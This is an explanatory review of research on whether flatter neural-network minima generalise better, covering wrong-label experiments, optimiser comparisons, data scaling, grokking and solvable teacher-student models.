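Whether flatter minima have lower test error depends on what made the minima differ. Adding training examples makes networks sharper by the same measure whether the labels are correct or wrong, but correctly labelled examples make test error much lower and wrongly labelled ones raise it. Comparisons between optimisers, or between early and late stages of training, give mixed results.

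### Adding wrong labels

To produce their bad solutions in 2017, Wu and colleagues kept 512 MNIST images as the training set, gave wrong labels to other images, and minimised

(loss on the 512 images) + γ × (loss on the wrongly labelled images)

Changing γ and the number of wrongly labelled images produced dozens of networks with 3,781 parameters each. All of them classified the 512 images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy varied widely.

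The networks with poor test accuracy had much larger values of V(k), the sum of the logarithms of the k largest Hessian eigenvalues, and therefore much smaller estimated volumes. The same pattern appeared in a larger network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the Frobenius norm of the Hessian in place of V(k). But V(k) could hardly distinguish minima with similar test accuracy, perhaps because it is only a rough estimate of volume.

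This is a serious limitation, because V(k) worked best on networks that have to be produced deliberately, and realistic training choices make only small differences to test accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained three networks on 10,000 MNIST images, switching from full-batch gradient descent to SGD raised test accuracy by 0.02 to 1.5 percentage points.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a similar experiment with photographs of house numbers. Huang and colleagues used the dataset's 531,000 extra images to teach a network wrong answers. A normally trained network had 97.1% test accuracy and the mistrained one 28.2%, although both fitted the training set perfectly. Test accuracy and the volume estimated from random directions both fell as the share of wrong answers increased.

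One explanation for the link between flatness and test error is the distance between the training points and the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. A random change to the weights moves this boundary. In a mistrained network, many training points lie in small regions surrounded by another class's region, so even a slight movement of the boundary misclassifies them.

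This explanation also predicts that a preference for volume should do harm when the natural boundary is sharp. Huang and colleagues tested this on red and blue points arranged in rings, where the natural boundary is a circle. Training found the circle when the gap between the innermost rings was wide. When they narrowed the gap, the circle passed so close to the points that it became sharp, and training found contorted boundaries instead.

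In the experiments with wrong labels, the bad networks learn wrong answers, but they also have to fit more examples than the good ones. Fitting more examples might by itself reduce their volume. The same problem affects the mistrained ConvNeXt that Scherlis and Belrose measured. A fair test needs a comparison with networks that fit extra examples with correct labels. Fan, Sandlund and Ko made this comparison in 2025.

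### Changing the optimiser and its settings

An influential experiment in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* varied the batch size, the number of examples used for each gradient step. As Taleghani and colleagues recount, it found that batches larger than the typical 32 to 512 examples led to worse generalisation and to sharper minima, as measured by the largest loss near each minimum. Fan, Sandlund and Ko later found the same pattern on MNIST using volume estimated from random directions.

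A correlation found by varying batch size might not hold when other settings change. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and tested more than 40 measures. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sharpness-based measures had the highest correlation with generalisation in the 2019 study.

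Even the highest correlation may not be high. Cheng and colleagues quote the scores of two of these measures, which combine sharpness with the size of the weights. The measure based on the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights scored 0.360, and the one based on the largest rise scored 0.398. These scores are Kendall correlations, averaged over comparisons in which one setting changes at a time. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.398 means the measure ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving the size of the weights out of the measures made little difference to the scores.

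A measure with a good average can also be wrong every time in some situations. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) checked 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one kind of change to the training set-up. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of situations, but only on the house numbers.

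*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* raised the same doubts about rescaling-invariant sharpness. The correlation was clearly positive in restricted settings, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentations. It disappeared when the study compared all the models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers, even within groups that shared augmentations.

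Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) provides a more direct test because it is designed to change flatness itself. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximately minimises the worst loss within a ball of radius ρ. In the experiments of Fan, Sandlund and Ko, SAM found minima with larger estimated volumes than AdamW did, and test accuracy improved. The improvement was small on MNIST, from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 0.1% of it. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that SAM reduced the sharpness of fake-speech detectors, and that sharpness correlated moderately to strongly with error on five of six datasets that differed from the training data.

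But SAM's success doesn't prove that low curvature improves generalisation, because SAM may help in other ways. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue without improving generalisation. It also cites Compagnoni and colleagues, who concluded that SAM implicitly penalises the size of the gradient rather than the Hessian.

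Newer studies have found stronger correlations using other measures. Taleghani and colleagues trained 84 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seed. Relative flatness of the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the generalisation gap, although a straight-line fit explained only 34% of the variation. SGD with momentum gave flatter solutions and smaller gaps than AdamW at every learning rate, so part of the correlation may reflect some other difference between the two optimisers.

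*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a stronger correlation with the generalization gap than other sharpness measures have. Rényi sharpness measures how unequal the Hessian's eigenvalues are, so a minimum with nearly equal eigenvalues counts as flat. Since equal eigenvalues give the smallest volume for a fixed trace, Rényi sharpness and volume tend to rank minima with the same trace in opposite orders. The measure has an adjustable constant, and the paper plots the version with the highest correlation, which favors Rényi sharpness in the comparison.

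*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that many generalisation measures are fragile, gives a flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes a fragility score of about 0.5. The number of parameters, which training can't change, scores 0, and some PAC-Bayes measures based on the size of the weights score about 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues think earlier studies lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into a single number. If network A has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than network B, they expect A to have the smaller generalisation gap. They count how often this prediction fails, ignoring pairs of networks in which one is sharper and the other more complex. They test all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures.

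With suitable measures, sharpness and complexity together explained the gap well across many, though not all, architectures, optimisers and datasets. The size of the change to the weights usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Measures based on larger changes often worked substantially better, while the ordinary second derivative could fail. One likely reason is that confident predictions make the curvature tiny without making the network equally tolerant of larger changes. This counts against any summary of the Hessian, including the pseudo-determinant. The most reliable measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which doesn't depend on the parameterisation.

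### Changing the amount of training data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds the comparison missing from the wrong-label experiments by using larger training sets whose extra examples had correct labels. Fan, Sandlund and Ko measured every network's volume using only the loss on the small set.

To estimate a volume, they drew 500 random directions and scaled each one to the size of the network's weights, layer by layer or filter by filter. They moved along each direction until the loss on the small set reached 0.1, or 0.01 in modular arithmetic, where losses are much lower.

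Fully connected networks trained on 60 MNIST images had an average test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for those trained on all 60,000. Both kinds of network fitted the 60 images, but those trained on only 60 had the larger volume, so ranking the networks by volume put them in the wrong order. The result was similar for CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 19.7% for networks trained on 50 images and 52.8% for those trained on the full dataset.

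This result contradicts the general claim that, among minima with the same training loss, the flatter ones generalise better. It is consistent with the volume hypothesis, which concerns the solutions that training finds, because training on 60 images does find the larger region. The better solution exists in the same loss landscape but occupies so little volume that training needs more data to find it.

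Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set still reduced the volume noticeably, and by more than adding the same number of correctly labelled examples. Fan, Sandlund and Ko conclude that most sharp minima generalise badly but a few generalise very well. The earlier experiments had sampled only sharp minima that generalise badly.

As described earlier, the volume estimates are weak because random directions almost never line up with the longest directions of the region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko approximate the log volume by n log r, where r is the longest of the 500 distances, so their volume comparison is a comparison of distances. This makes the result less certain for volume but more general for flatness. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shortest distance in the small-data networks was longer than the longest distance in the full-data networks, so measures based on the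 average or shortest distance would rank the networks the same way.

They also show that rescaling doesn't affect this type of estimate in the valley ab = 1, but leave open whether this is true in higher dimensions. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it multiplies the volume reachable along them by α^(n₁ − n₂), the same factor as in Dinh and colleagues' proof. The estimate therefore stays the same only if the two layers have the same number of weights. When the numbers differ, scaling the directions to the size of the weights corrects for the change in volume.

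Fan, Sandlund and Ko also measured each network's volume using the loss on its own full training set. In image classification, the longest distance r followed a power law in the number of training examples N,

r ∝ N^α

with a negative exponent α.

| Network | Exponent α | Distance left after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
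| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

These modest changes in distance imply enormous changes in volume. The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so reducing every distance to 28% would divide the volume by about 10^129,000.

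The power law held over three orders of magnitude, but its exponent depended on how it was measured. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the MNIST exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and leaving the directions unscaled changed it to −0.09. Convolutional networks, which do better on images, had exponents closer to zero than fully connected ones. This may be because a network suited to the task already behaves sensibly on examples it hasn't seen, so new data restrict it less.

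The exceptions were modular arithmetic and the spiral classification task known as the "swiss roll". Where the networks trained on more data had larger volumes, flatter minima generalised better. Neither task showed a power law. The differences in volume were no larger than those between random seeds, and on the swiss roll, changing the loss threshold could reverse which networks had the larger volumes.

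Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained 50 networks on each of several fixed datasets, varying only the random starting weights. They found that the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and that its strength depended on the task and the amount of data. They suggest that flatness matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the task but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy.

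### Changing the length of training

Grokking networks memorise their training data first and generalise much later, so researchers can check whether flatness changes at the same time as test accuracy. They usually train the networks on modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Three recent studies of grokking reached different conclusions about flatness.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer with weight decay for a million steps. Relative flatness, which despite its name is larger at sharper minima, stayed high in the layer before the output while the network was memorising and dropped sharply when generalisation began. Neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations cluster by class, started earlier.

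Han and colleagues also intervened in training. Preventing the clusters from forming didn't harm generalisation, but rewarding sharpness delayed it, even in image classifiers and language models that don't normally grok. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. They don't consider it sufficient, because the training data must also represent the task well in the network's internal features. The delay is better evidence that flatness matters than a correlation would be, but a reward strong enough to keep a network sharp could slow its learning in other ways.

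*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* tested whether making a network flatter is enough to cause grokking. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition, using SAM, weight decay, both or neither. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did the 20 runs without SAM or weight decay. Of the 200 runs that used weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. The table gives averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 113.

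| Training | Runs that generalised | Final validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (larger means sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM only, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.3 | 2,072 |

Both sets of networks that generalised were sharper, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, than both sets that memorised. Relative flatness was less consistently related to generalisation. Adding weight decay to ordinary training lowered its average from 48 to 9.2, as Han and colleagues would predict, although the values varied a lot between runs in both cases. But the networks with the lowest relative flatness never generalised and those with the highest did, so a low value was neither necessary nor sufficient for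 generalisation in these runs.

Two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone had average eigenvalues in the tens of thousands. Nearly all of these networks passed 99% validation accuracy during training, but their final accuracy averaged only 82% to 88%. Their extreme sharpness may therefore reflect unstable training rather than the solutions that generalised.

The networks' confidence could explain much of the disagreement. Without weight decay, training can keep making the predictions more certain, which leaves cross-entropy with almost no curvature. Harwani makes this criticism of relative flatness, but it applies equally to the largest eigenvalue. Harwani also divided the eigenvalue by the squared length of the weights, but this can't remove the effect, because curvature falls exponentially as the margin grows. The flattest networks may have been the most confident about answers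 they had memorised. The experiment is good evidence that a low top eigenvalue doesn't cause generalisation, but it doesn't show whether a large volume does.

When weight decay was already present, SAM made grokking up to four times faster. For the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, the median run at ρ = 1 needed about a quarter as many passes through the data as with weight decay alone. The benefit shrank when ρ was too large. SAM also sped up learning on image and text tasks, so it seems to help networks leave memorising solutions once something else favours better ones.

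Harwani supports this account with a theorem about a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorising solution uses one hidden unit for each training example. A generalising solution can use just four, one for each combination of the first two numbers. If r is the scale of the weights, the trace of the Hessian is the same for both solutions:

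r² + (d + 1)/r²

With enough training examples, the generalising solution has smaller weights in total, so weight decay favours it.

The theorem shows that the trace can't distinguish the two solutions, but their volumes differ. Take a network wide enough for either solution, with d = 20, r = 1 and 1,000 training examples. Both traces are then 22. In the memorising solution, each example has its own unit, so the output gradients are perpendicular and the Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.022. In the generalising solution, all the examples that share a unit have gradients in the same 19-dimensional space, so the four units give at most 76 nonzero eigenvalues, with an average of at least 0.29. With a damping constant of 10⁻⁴, the damped determinant gives the generalising solution at least 10^1,040 times the volume. Harwani's example therefore supports using volume rather than the trace.

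In the third study, however, Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that estimated volume fell while test accuracy rose dramatically. They trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, during which the training loss hardly changed. The volume fell steadily, starting before test accuracy began to rise. Longer training on MNIST had almost no effect on volume, so the decline isn't a general result of longer training.

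They suggest that the final network is simple but not flat, and cite evidence that networks become more compressible during grokking. Similarly, the earlier constraint that 1,000 weights all equal the same number is easy to describe, but the weights that satisfy it take up very little volume.

These three results can all be correct because they concern different quantities. Han and colleagues measured one layer, which can become flatter while the whole network becomes sharper. Harwani compared networks trained with different penalties, while the other two studies mainly followed networks over time. Fan, Sandlund and Ko's estimate depends on distances in typical random directions, so it could miss an increase in volume that comes from having more flat directions, as in Harwani's four-unit solution. Nobody has shown that the pseudo-determinant or the true volume changes in a consistent direction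 when a network groks.

### Solvable models

In a simple enough model, researchers can derive both the Hessian's eigenvalues and the test error from theory, which avoids the problems of estimating them. In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) analysed a two-layer network in which each hidden unit sees a separate part of the input. A "teacher" network with random weights labels the data, and a "student" with the same structure learns from the labelled data. Only the first layer's weights can change, so rescaling can't distort the comparison.

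They calculated the mean, largest and smallest eigenvalues in the limit of a very large network, leaving out a few isolated eigenvalues. They then varied the ratio of training examples to parameters, N/n, and checked whether each of the three fell along with the test error. Simulations with 2,000 parameters and 20 hidden units agreed well with the theory.

When the student had to reproduce the teacher's numerical output, the mean and largest eigenvalues fell as the test error fell, so the loss was flatter by these measures when the test error was lower. The smallest eigenvalue fell with the test error only when there were fewer examples than parameters. Fan, Sandlund and Ko found the opposite relationship between flatness and test error for image classifiers, where more data reduced both the test error and the size of the low-loss region.

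When the student had to learn only the sign of the teacher's output, the relationship between the three measures and test error depended on the amount of data. With few examples per parameter, all three measures fell as test error fell. With more data and weak regularisation, the low-loss solutions split into many clusters, and the measures had almost no relation to test error. With still more data, the student recovered the teacher's weights, and flatter minima sometimes had higher test error.

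Annesi and colleagues note that changing the amount of data also changes the loss landscape, so their results may not apply to different minima of the same loss. They also didn't study the product of the eigenvalues. But they found that the relationship can reverse even in a model with no rescaling symmetry and almost no measurement error, so better estimates alone wouldn't make the conflicting experiments agree.

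### Language models and the case for giving up

There is less evidence from language models, and it is mostly discouraging. Tang and colleagues report that the usual sharpness measures often predict how well convolutional networks generalise but largely fail to do so for language models. The power law they found in the Hessian's eigenvalues often predicted generalisation during training, but only in some cases.

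One likely reason is that large language models often stop training far from a minimum, as the large negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found suggest. The usual arguments for flatness also concern the gap between training error and test error, and this gap is small if a model sees most of its training text only once.

The LessWrong post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that the matrix J of output gradients is more useful to study than the Hessian. In its view, the loss derivatives in the Hessian are uninteresting because they mostly show how far the outputs are from their targets, while J shows how every output responds to every weight. The product JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel.

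For squared loss at a perfect fit, the pseudo-determinant still depends on the kernel, because pdet H equals det(JJᵀ/N). But the determinant reduces the kernel to one number and covers only the training inputs. For example, a network might behave like a linear model, start with an output of 0 everywhere and train on a single example with a target of 1. If the output gradient on that example has length 1, the pseudo-determinant is 1. After training, the output on a new input whose gradient also has length 1 is 1 if the two gradients are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The pseudo-determinant is the same in both cases, while the kernel between the two inputs equals the output on the new input.

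A commenter replied that the idea is partly right according to singular learning theory. For a Bayesian learner with enough data, the shape of the loss around a minimum controls generalisation, but second derivatives can't capture that shape, as in the earlier example of x⁴. The commenter also said the theory already describes behaviour well with about 200 examples.

This reply supports using volume, not the Hessian, and it concerns the loss averaged over all possible data. A training loss based on 60 images can have many minima that this average doesn't have. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the MNIST experiment, in which the larger region contained the worse networks.
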